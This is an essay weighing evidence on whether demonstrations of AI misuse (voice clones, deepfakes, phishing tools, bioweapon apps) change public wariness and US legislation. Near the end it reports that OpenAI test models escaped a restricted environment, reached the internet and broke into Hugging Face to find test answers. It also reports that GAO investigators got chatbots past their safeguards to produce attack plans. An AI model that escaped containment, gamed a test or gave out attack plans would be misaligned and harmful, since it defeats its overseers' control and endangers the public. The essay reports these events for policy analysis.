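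Earlier experiments suggest that some of these effects will be small, so the study needs many participants. With 800 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 SD between watchers and readers. It would have the same chance of detecting an effect of about 0.10 SD from being a target or an operator, because those estimates use four groups. If a quarter of participants dropped out before the last survey, these detectable effects would rise to about 0.16 and 0.11 SD. The study would include 4,800 people, no more than the largest of Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, although cloning 1,600 voices would cost more than showing headlines. Participants would have to consent to the cloning beforehand, and the researchers should delete the recordings afterwards.

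Researchers should survey participants immediately after the session, a week later and three months later. The later surveys should look unrelated to the experiment, as Margalit and Raviv's did, so that people don't give the answers they think the researchers want. The surveys should ask about concern, support for particular laws, and behaviour, such as whether the participant has agreed a code word with anyone. They should also ask about a few dangers that weren't demonstrated, to see whether worry about voice cloning spreads to other dangers or replaces worry about them.

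Some questions need a right answer. The researchers could clone 100 voices in advance, count how many fool a panel of listeners, and ask participants to guess the number. If the true figure is 60, and the readers guess 58 on average while the targets guess 85, the demonstration has made people more worried and less accurate. To test whether hand-picked examples cause such an overestimate, the researchers could play a randomly chosen clone to half of the participants and the best available clone to the other half.

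A version for congressional staff would have to be smaller. It should assign whole offices to either a demonstration or a memo, because colleagues talk to each other. With one staff member from each of 200 offices, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large difference, about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference should be at least that large if demonstrators are right that seeing a capability for oneself is qualitatively different from being told about it. The offices that got the memo could have the demonstration three months later, after they had answered the last survey.

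## Do people get better at spotting attacks, or only more suspicious?

Many employers already give their staff a hands-on demonstration of phishing. The security department sends a fake phishing email without warning, and anyone who clicks the link sees a web page that says it was a test and gives advice on spotting the next attack. The industry calls this embedded training. The employee is the simulated target, as Krietzberg was in CivAI's session, and the employer can keep sending fake emails and counting clicks for months. The results therefore measure what people do, rather than the survey answers that most studies of belief rely on.

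### Phishing tests at work

In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, randomly assigned its staff to five groups for eight months of monthly phishing tests. In four groups, people who clicked got training. Depending on the group, they got either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them, as either a plain page or an interactive exercise with questions. In the fifth group, people who clicked got an error message and never learned that the email was a test. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed the results for 19,789 employees and ten emails in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*.

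Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The choice of email mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

An improvement this small hardly protects an organisation, because an attacker can email many people and needs only one of them to click. The control group's click rate averaged about 14% across the ten emails. If 20 people each independently have a 14% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 95% (1 − 0.86²⁰). Cutting each person's chance to 12% lowers that only to 92%.

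However, the 1.7-point average probably understates the effect on people who saw the training, because only employees who clicked saw it. About 10% of employees had clicked after the first month and 56% after the eighth. If roughly 30% had seen the training by the time a typical email arrived, and only they benefited, their click rate fell by nearly 6 points (1.7 ÷ 0.3). A demonstration in a hearing room reaches everyone present, so the larger figure may be a better guide to what it could achieve.

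Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who were given an exercise but didn't finish it. This is the trial's most encouraging result for hands-on teaching, but the exercise may not have caused the difference. Employees chose whether to finish, and careful people may be more likely both to finish exercises and to check links.

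Ho and colleagues reply that people who finished the plain page did no better than those who didn't, which would be odd if finishing were merely a sign of being careful. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the interactive exercise required people to answer every question, and fewer finished it. Those who finished this harder task may have been unusually careful to begin with.

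An earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months and found that an optional training page made them more likely to fall for later phishing emails. One explanation the researchers consider is that the page gave employees a false sense that the IT department was protecting them. A demonstration could backfire in the same way if the audience leaves thinking that experts have the problem under control. Short warnings at the top of suspicious emails did help, and longer ones that gave reasons were not significantly better.

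Some of the same researchers later tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of being reminded of the threat. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some of those who failed a test got training, while others got only a notice warning of consequences if they failed again. The notice worked at least as well as the training. The researchers concluded that the tests help by reminding people of the threat, not by teaching them, and even the most susceptible employees they interviewed said the training contained nothing new. But because the notice also warned of consequences, some employees may have responded to fear of trouble with their manager rather than to the reminder.

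If demonstrations work mainly as reminders, their effect on behaviour probably won't last. Ho and colleagues review earlier studies in which people's scores on security quizzes fell to their starting level within four or five months, and in one case within a month. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had just taken the compulsory annual security course clicked on simulated phishing links about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

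### Newer trials and tailored emails

Some newer results are more favourable to interactive exercises. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied about 4,000 people at an American financial technology firm, comparing no training, a lecture, and the same lecture followed by an interactive phishing exercise. The interactive group reported phishing emails 37% more often than the untrained group and 25% more often than the lecture group. Rozema and Davis call the effect modest. For example, if 6% of untrained staff reported a fake email, a 37% increase would raise that to only about 8%.

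Even so, a small rise in reporting may be worth more than a small fall in clicks, since the attacker still needs only one click, and a single report lets the security department start warning everybody else. If each of 20 recipients has an 8% chance of reporting instead of 6%, the chance of at least one report rises from 71% to 81%. Lain and colleagues' 2021 trial suggests that employees' reports can expose a new phishing campaign within minutes.

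Compulsory training may also have helped in Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues' *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which covers more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies. Anyone who fell for a test email had to complete a short course before returning to work, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But everyone was in the same programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also ranged from one that fooled 36% of its recipients to one that fooled nobody, so an easier run of emails could produce a similar decline. In Lain and colleagues' 2024 study, making the most susceptible employees complete the training brought no significant improvement.

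Failing a harmless test may even embolden some people. At a large research university, 20% of staff who clicked on one test also clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Part of this gap exists because some people always click more than others. After accounting for that, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) estimates from data on 19,341 staff that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. People who engaged with the page were more likely to click again than people who dismissed it.

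Training pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the effect, while pages that marked up the clues in the email made it slightly worse. The university had not assigned the training at random, so hidden differences between people could explain some of this. Demonstrators still have reason to take the possibility seriously, because CivAI's phishing tool also invites users to click a dangerous link and see where it leads, and nothing bad happens to them.

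AI-written emails make some of the usual advice less useful. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that a language model had tailored to them at four levels of detail. The least detailed emails mentioned only their workplace, and the most detailed also used their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that workers would say they'd click rose by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Wrong or vague details had the opposite effect and made people suspicious.

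The workers knew that all the emails were simulated phishing, so their answers don't predict how they would behave with a real inbox. Still, someone who expects phishing to be clumsy and impersonal could easily trust a message that mentions a real colleague. Showing them a tailored email should correct that expectation, but the survey didn't test whether it would also help them resist the next one.

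### Why catching more fakes is not enough

How employees treat genuine emails matters as much as whether they click on fake ones, because someone who stops clicking on links altogether will pass every phishing test but also miss genuine requests.

Suppose someone judges 100 real items and 100 fakes. Before a demonstration, they flag 60 of the fakes and wrongly flag 20 of the real items. They are right about 60 fakes and 80 real items, which is 140 out of 200, or 70%. After the demonstration, they flag 75 fakes and 35 real items. They are now right about 75 fakes and 65 real items, which is still 140 out of 200.

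This person has become readier to call things fake but no better at telling fakes from real items. A researcher who had shown them only fakes would still report a large improvement, from 60% to 75%. If the person had flagged 75 fakes and still only 20 real items, their accuracy would have risen to 77.5%, a gain in discernment.

Outside experiments, fakes are usually much rarer than real items, so indiscriminate suspicion does more harm. Among 10,000 items of which 100 are fake, the same change in behaviour catches 15 more fakes and wrongly flags 1,485 more real items. That is worthwhile only if being fooled once is at least 99 times as bad as doubting a real item.

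For fraud, that condition is often easy to meet. A person who gets a call from a relative who urgently needs money can hang up and ring back, which takes a minute or two, while being fooled could cost thousands of dollars. A voice-cloning demonstration that only made people more suspicious could therefore still protect them, as long as they check and don't simply refuse to help. The condition is harder to meet for political videos, because most viewers can't quickly check one, and a viewer who rejects genuine footage loses true information about a candidate.

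### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

The evidence of indiscriminate suspicion is also clearest for political videos. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments from 2020 in which some participants saw a warning above a video. They read that computer scientists were worried about deepfakes and that software could now make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning didn't indicate whether the video itself was fake.

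In the first experiment, 1,396 participants watched a video of an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the original video and half saw a deepfake of it. They rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake, from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video, or about 0.3 and 0.5 SD. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance, so the warning may not have made participants worse at telling real videos from fake ones, but there is no sign that it made them better.

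In the second experiment, 1,925 people watched real footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect abortion rights. The warning, a true but general statement about deepfakes, raised their suspicion by 0.26 points. It also made them 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had once supported women's access to abortion.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, got a slightly different result with a video of a fictional official confessing to taking a bribe. A general warning about deepfakes didn't significantly change whether people thought the video was fake, but it made them less sure that the official was guilty, whether they watched the real video or the deepfake. The drop was larger for the deepfake, but with about 40 people in each group, that difference may be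 due to chance.

Clark and Lewandowsky also told some participants that the real video was a deepfake, and on average these people leaned towards believing this false claim. A politician caught on camera can exploit this by dismissing genuine footage as AI-made, an opportunity researchers call the liar's dividend. The excuse is especially likely to work on a public that has heard a lot about deepfakes but can't recognise them.

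These were written warnings that gave people no help in telling real videos from fakes. A demonstration shows people a fake instead of only mentioning that fakes exist, so it could teach them more. But whatever makes it persuasive could also make them more suspicious of everything.

### Text, pictures and a game

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of short training on 1,200 Americans, of whom 1,112 remained after exclusions. One group read about common mistakes in AI-made images, such as extra fingers, impossible shadows and garbled writing. Another read the same text beside example pictures. A third played a game with the same text and pictures, in which they had 30 seconds to click on each mistake for points. A fourth judged ten images and were told after each one whether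 they were right, and a fifth read a paragraph about how image generators work. Everyone then judged ten fake and five real images, and many judged new ones two weeks later.

The table gives the percentages of fake and real images they identified correctly. The average column weights the two equally, like the accuracy figure in the example with 200 items.

| Training | Fakes caught | Real images recognised | Average of the two | Fakes caught two weeks later |
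|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 63.5 |
| Text | 68.8 | 83.0 | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| Text with pictures | 74.3 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 68.4 |
| Game | 65.7 | 81.4 | 73.5 | 61.5 |
| Feedback | 60.0 | 84.3 | 72.1 | 63.6 |
| How generators work | 64.5 | 84.0 | 74.2 | 64.0 |

Only the text, with or without pictures, clearly helped people catch more fakes. People who got the text with pictures caught 13 percentage points more fakes than the untrained group, a large gain for a few minutes' training. But on an equal mix of real and fake images, they were only about 4.5 points more accurate. After two weeks, no trained group was significantly better than the untrained group at catching fakes.

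In a second study, with 561 people, the game was no better than plain text at teaching people to spot fake images. Players caught 77.7% of the fakes, text readers 79.8% and untrained people 68.5%. But players recognised only 74.8% of the real images, compared with 83.3% for the untrained group. Their average for the two kinds of image was 76.3%, against 75.9% for the untrained group, so nearly all of their apparent improvement came from being more suspicious of images in general.

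People shown the text with pictures again did best in the second study, catching 81.1% of fakes with no loss of accuracy on real images. They still had an advantage in catching fakes two weeks later, at 77.5% against 68.9%. Concrete examples therefore seem to help, as demonstrators believe, but making people hunt for the mistakes under time pressure added nothing useful.

Geissler and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that, except for the game in the second study, the training didn't make people more sceptical of real images. In the main study, the people who saw pictures recognised 4 points fewer real images than the untrained group. The margin of error ran from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 1, so the result doesn't rule out a loss.

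Training that contains only fakes may be one cause of excess suspicion. Another team proposed this explanation after its training made people call too many faces synthetic. Geissler and colleagues mention it, and some of their own results fit it. Their feedback group was the only one that practised on real photographs as well as fakes. It recognised real images at least as well as the untrained group in both studies, though it didn't catch noticeably more fakes. Most deepfake demonstrations show only fakes. Adding a few real photographs, and asking the audience to tell them from the fakes before giving the answers, would take almost no effort.

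Learning about the technology did little to help people tell real media from fake. Demonstrations such as the Deepfake Sandbox, which make a fake and then explain what it means for society, may therefore inform people about deepfakes without helping them recognise one.

Training in specific clues also goes out of date. As image generators stop drawing extra fingers, someone who has learned to count fingers may start treating a normal hand as proof that a photograph is real. People already tend to overestimate their ability to detect fakes, as Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) found in *Unmasking Illusions* when they had 110 people judge 40 videos, half of them fake.

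### Playing the attacker

In the online game *Bad News*, players act as producers of disinformation and learn manipulative tactics by using them. The game is based on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weakened form of manipulation, like a vaccine, helps people resist the real thing. It resembles CivAI's phishing tool, in which users also play the attacker.

Geissler and colleagues cite research in which a game of this kind reduced the credibility of misinformation more than graphics did, without making people doubt accurate information. They suggest that their own game did worse because it used points and a timer to keep people interested, whereas *Bad News* players learn by playing the role.

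In 2023, however, the psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Most of those studies had compared people's average ratings of true and false news. The reanalysis instead used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which measures people's ability to tell true news from false separately from any general tendency to favour one answer.

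In ROC analysis, the researcher tries every cut-off on the rating scale. If people rate how fake a news item seems from 1 to 7, the researcher first counts only ratings of 7 as "fake", then ratings of 6 or 7, and so on. For each cut-off, the researcher plots the share of false items flagged as fake against the share of true items flagged, and the points form a curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen false item got a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means people did no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect discernment. If someone becomes one point more suspicious of everything, the order of the items stays the same and so does the area.

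By this measure, the games didn't improve discernment when the true and false items were comparable. Players became more likely to call any news false, as in the example with 200 items. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that acting as the attacker teaches people to recognise attacks. The games were about manipulative news, not phishing or cloned voices, so the result may not carry over. Still, anyone who claims that a hands-on tool builds resistance should also test it on genuine items.

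### Known fakes still influence people

Recognising a fake doesn't fully protect people from being influenced by it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, 75 people watched the official's confession after being warned that this particular video was a deepfake. Of the 52 who agreed that it was fake, 54% still judged him guilty because of what he said in it. A control group of 100 people watched a version with the incriminating words covered by noise, and 12% judged him guilty on the basis of the video. In another experiment, a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat, and half of the people who knew that the video was fake still believed the confession.

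Some of this may have an innocent explanation. Participants knew nothing about the official except the video, and they may have treated his confession as part of a story, just as a cinema audience thinks the murderer is guilty even though the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

But similar effects have appeared with politicians. PsyPost's *deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe that deepfakes of politicians were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Warnings about media literacy had almost no effect. Bad feelings toward the politicians had largely faded by the end of the week, though nobody repeated the false story during the experiment.

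A demonstrator who says a video is fake may therefore still harm the person in it, if only for a few days. CivAI invites visitors to its public phishing tool to name a public figure, and its email to Krietzberg put a real coworker into a made-up legal case. Demonstrators can avoid the problem by using a volunteer who is in the room, as CivAI did with Lowenthal in Sacramento.

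## What lawmakers said and did after seeing demonstrations

Even if demonstrations don't teach people to recognise fakes, they could be worthwhile if they lead officials to make good laws. Organisers have been showing AI misuse to American officials since at least 2023, so there has been time for laws to follow. It is harder to trace what officials did later than what they said right after the demonstrations, which is mostly what journalists have reported.

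### A box of test tubes and a cloned voice

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube onto the White House grounds to brief officials on how chatbots could teach people to make dangerous viruses. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024).

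This was apparently the box that MIT genetic engineer Kevin Esvelt had helped fill, though Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* does not name the colleague who carried it.

Some people credit the briefing with influencing the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that October, and the order's contents are consistent with that. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, notes that biological risk comes up in the order's provisions on model testing, company reporting and security reviews of federal data. The order also addresses the screening of DNA purchases. CSET thought this might surprise people in a document about AI, but it is a natural response to being shown a box of ingredients that someone had managed to obtain.

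But the order would probably have covered biology without the box. The Department of Health and Human Services had already published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned Congress about AI and biological weapons a few months before Biden signed. The box may have strengthened the biology provisions or given them higher priority, but only the people who drafted the order could confirm that.

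The Trump administration revoked the order and cast doubt on a 2024 policy meant to make companies screen their buyers, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A demonstration persuades the White House officials who see it, but a new president brings in different ones. Three former officials told the newspaper that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a subcommittee hearing on AI on 16 May 2023 with a recording that sounded like him warning that technology was outpacing regulation. ChatGPT had written the words, and voice software trained on his Senate speeches had spoken them. The room chuckled, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Writes US Senator's Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023). Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the software had produced an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender.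 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules.

Blumenthal reminded the audience of the recording at the subcommittee's next hearing, according to his office's transcript, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. At another hearing, on a framework for AI law, he said he hoped to present legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2026, 40 months after the recording, he and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley were still asking for a vote on a bill.

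That bill would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, so it has little to do with cloned voices. Blumenthal staged the demonstration himself, so he isn't an example of someone it persuaded. The only recorded reaction was laughter, so if it persuaded anyone else in the room, there is no record of it.

### Shows for legislators and their staff

CivAI held a session for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025, sponsored by two civic groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and Common Cause California. The software cloned the face and voice of Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, with his permission, and wrote fake news stories and tweets about polling stations closing on Election Day because of threats. Lowenthal told Pluribus News that the session was "more than educational" and "a wake-up call for policymakers", and he called the clones "strikingly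 accurate".

California was already legislating on AI before CivAI's session. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed at least 17 bills on generative AI the year before, and legislators were considering dozens more. Montana had just become the 25th state with a law on election deepfakes, and more than half of the states had laws against sexual deepfakes. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sexual images shared without consent, within about a week of the session. If California has passed another deepfake law since then, the session is one of many possible causes and probably a minor one.

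Michael Moore, the Arizona security official who shows CivAI's material to election staff, told Pluribus News that "we get a lot more people saying, 'Oh wow, I really get it now.'" His case is a little more promising than Lowenthal's because election officials can change their own procedures without passing a law, but he did not describe any changes they had made.

The exhibition that the Center for AI Policy held in a House office building in February 2025 had fewer visible results. The group had hoped for legislation, but no bill, vote or hearing seems to have followed. Representative Bill Foster, who tried the tools there, is a physicist, and Lowenthal is a technology entrepreneur. Legislators with technical backgrounds are probably more eager than others to attend such events, and may also have the least to learn from them. In the experiments with simulated disasters and in the audience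 at the Harvard talk, the people who responded were mostly newcomers to the subject.

TIME reported in January 2026 that CivAI had given about two dozen private demonstrations of an app that produced apparent instructions for biological weapons. The audiences were lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees. TIME called the app "a new lobbying tool", and CivAI wanted officials to take the technology more seriously.

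TIME described only one reaction, from senior staff who had just heard from an AI company's lobbyists that guardrails prevented such answers. Hiregowdara introduced this as "one pretty noteworthy meeting", so the other meetings were presumably less dramatic. Choosing the most striking of two dozen meetings exaggerates how officials react, just as choosing the most striking of 30 prompts exaggerates how a model behaves. CivAI's outside experts had judged the output that shocked the staff largely correct, but Google could not verify it. TIME did not report that the staff or anyone else acted on it afterwards.

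### Members of Congress at the keyboard

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and NCITE held a closed session where all House members could question uncensored models directly. NCITE (2026) reports that members and its own students typed in scenarios about attacks and explosives, and that the models answered in detail. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, told reporters that he had asked a model how to abduct a fellow member and that it had answered in less than three seconds.

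Members who spoke afterwards emphasized different points. Gabe Evans of Colorado stressed that the models answered even a question about making a nuclear bomb. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, found it extraordinary that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. August Pfluger of Texas called it "really scary" and talked about the guardrails AI is supposed to have.

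Ogles's remark is the best supported of these. A member who has watched someone open a freely available model on a laptop knows that such models exist and that people can get them. Getting an answer in three seconds shows that the model will respond, but not whether its plan is useful, since a useless plan would have appeared just as fast.

The committee called the session bipartisan, but everyone it or NCITE quoted or named in a photograph was a Republican. Republicans run the committee, and its web page is headed "House Republicans see inside the adversary's playbook". The public accounts therefore reveal little about what Democrats thought.

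Pfluger was already worried about terrorists' use of new technology before the session. He had held a hearing on their use of the internet and new technology in March 2025. In November 2025, five months before the session, the House passed his bill requiring the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess every year how terrorist groups use generative AI, according to the Office of Rep. August Pfluger's *Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism*.

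The most visible development after the April session was more demonstrations. Anthropic showed Mythos to members of the committee in May, and NCITE came back in September with its seven laptops. The sessions are evidently useful to the committee, or at least popular with it. But no bill aimed at uncensored models seems to have come from them.

### The auditors' tests

In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced information someone could use in an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for example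 by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

The tests avoid some of the weaknesses of a live demonstration. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran one test on each of four chatbots and reported all the results, not just the successes. They checked the plans by visiting sites and consulting experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. They found that one plan put roads in the wrong place and that, in another case, high walls would have hidden the targets, but GAO still judged the plans viable.

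Four tests are not many, but they are enough to show that success is not a fluke. If a persistent tester succeeded only 40% of the time, the chance of four successes in four tests would be less than 3% (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026). This applies only to people who spend hours working around refusals, and it assumes that would-be attackers are as good at this as federal investigators.

GAO released the findings on 18 November 2026, with sensitive details removed. The companies replied that they keep improving their safeguards. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, told reporters "we need to act now" and promised that one of her first hearings would be about AI risks (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

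That is the most definite promise a lawmaker made after any of these cases. But Hassan had asked GAO to do the study, and her office had already publicised her part in introducing a bill on extreme risks from AI, including chemical and biological attacks. Her concern came before the tests and led to them. The tests probably didn't change her beliefs so much as give her evidence to show her colleagues, from an agency that neither party can easily dismiss as a lobby group.

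She also learned of the results from a written report. Almost nobody watched GAO's demonstration, but its findings got a more concrete response than Garbarino's three-second answer. One comparison between two politicians with different jobs can't show that reports work better, but it does suggest that a lawmaker doesn't have to try a demonstration personally to respond to it.

### How Congress reacted to real hacks

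On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a restricted environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

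The bill would require the makers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report serious incidents within 15 days. DHS could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The posted draft of the House AI "kill switch" bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) rightly calls this chronology significant. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) presented the bill and the hack together. But the sponsors already had a bill, and the hack gave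 them a better argument for it, so the bill doesn't show a real event getting results that no demonstration has achieved.

The bill might not have applied to the hack. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The hack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. If the sponsor had drafted the bill in response to the hack, the bill would surely have covered it.

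Lieu then used the story much as CivAI uses a deepfake. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) told readers that the model broke out because it was "just trying to finish its homework", and asked what would happen if somebody gave such a model bad intent. He also described his own experiments with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. He made a new email account for one because he couldn't predict what it would do with his real one. Lieu is one of three members of Congress with a computer science degree, so his experience, like Foster's, is not typical. But it shows a legislator drawing on hands-on use that no advocacy group had staged.

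In the Senate, the real hacks seem to have had the effect that Blumenthal's recording was meant to have. In September he and Hawley wrote to congressional leaders that incidents of AI agents breaking into public websites and systems "have removed lingering doubts" about the harm they could do. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the letter and other new efforts by members of both parties. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, with witnesses from two organisations that test AI models, a cybersecurity company and a law school (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026).

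Real events thus seem to have moved lawmakers more than demonstrations have. But insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI were giving public warnings in the same weeks, and Solender credits those warnings with reviving several bills. Because nobody staged the real hacks to persuade Congress, sceptics also can't complain that somebody chose the example, as they can with any demonstration.

Yet neither the hacks nor the warnings had produced a law by the end of November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Hawley each had an AI bill under way in the Senate in mid-September, but senators expected none of them to advance. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations between the parties had stalled by the end of that month. The House Speaker, Mike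 Johnson, had signalled that his chamber would do nothing before a six-week recess, and he didn't want to "smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

Solender points out that Congress tends to cooperate across party lines in a crisis, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The gun law is the best example, although it most closely followed the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, a month earlier. A hack that stole some internal data and login credentials is a much smaller shock than that shooting.

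Some of the obstacles would remain even if every member believed in the danger. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would set up federal oversight of advanced AI but, as introduced, would stop states from adding certain requirements. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep state laws if they were more protective. All three want regulation, but a demonstration of a cloned voice or a bomb recipe doesn't settle whether states should be able to regulate more strictly than the federal government.

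The executive branch moved faster, using powers it already had. According to Lieu, the government decided that the guardrails on Anthropic's two most powerful models were inadequate, and on 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led to the models going offline. Anthropic had shown Mythos to members of the House committee a few weeks earlier, but only the dates connect the two events.

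The Kill Switch Act is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, whose members have probably seen more AI demonstrations than any other members of Congress. This doesn't show that the demonstrations failed, because the bill has been there for only four months, including the recess, and doesn't address what NCITE showed. It applies only to systems that cost over $100 million to train and earn their operators at least $500 million a year, whereas a free model running on a laptop has no operator for DHS to contact.

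Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, when any bill that hasn't passed lapses. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, but in better circumstances, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking member of their leadership. If the bill passes next year, the election will be a more likely explanation than any demonstration.

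### Why the reactions are weak evidence

Members of Congress choose which demonstrations to attend, which could make the demonstrations look persuasive even if they had no effect. Suppose that 30% of the House's 435 members already want to regulate AI, and that 15% of them attend a session, compared with 5% of the other members. Of the about 35 members who attend, 56% already favour regulation, compared with 28% of those who stay away. A poll of both groups the next day would find twice as much support among those who attended, even though no one had changed their mind.

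Surveying lawmakers before and after the session would solve part of this problem, but nobody has published such a survey for any of these cases. The available evidence is quotations. Politicians who speak to reporters after a closed session have good reasons to sound alarmed, because alarm makes news and carries no risk for them. Those who thought the session was a stunt are more likely to say nothing. The organisers then republish the best remarks, as NCITE and the committee both did.

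Timing is also weak evidence that a demonstration led lawmakers to act, because Congress was so busy with AI in 2026. In the 30 days after NCITE's session on 1 September, Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill, Kennedy prepared another, two House members founded a caucus to work on federal AI rules, and the Senate subcommittee held its hearing. An organiser could claim any of these as a result, but the hacks and the insiders' warnings are more obvious causes of all of them. Someone who held a demonstration on almost any day that summer could have pointed to a similar list.

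Demonstrations could still be useful even if no law follows. A staffer who has used an uncensored model might write a better definition into a bill, or ask a lobbyist a harder question. The national security staff who saw CivAI's app may treat the next company's assurances differently. Newspapers would rarely report effects like these.

### What experiments with officials suggest

Experiments that randomly assign information to officials avoid the bias that arises when officials choose whether to attend a demonstration. None has involved AI, but two groups of researchers have studied how officials respond to evidence about other policies.

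Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy*. In one, they told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. In another, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs after learning the results.

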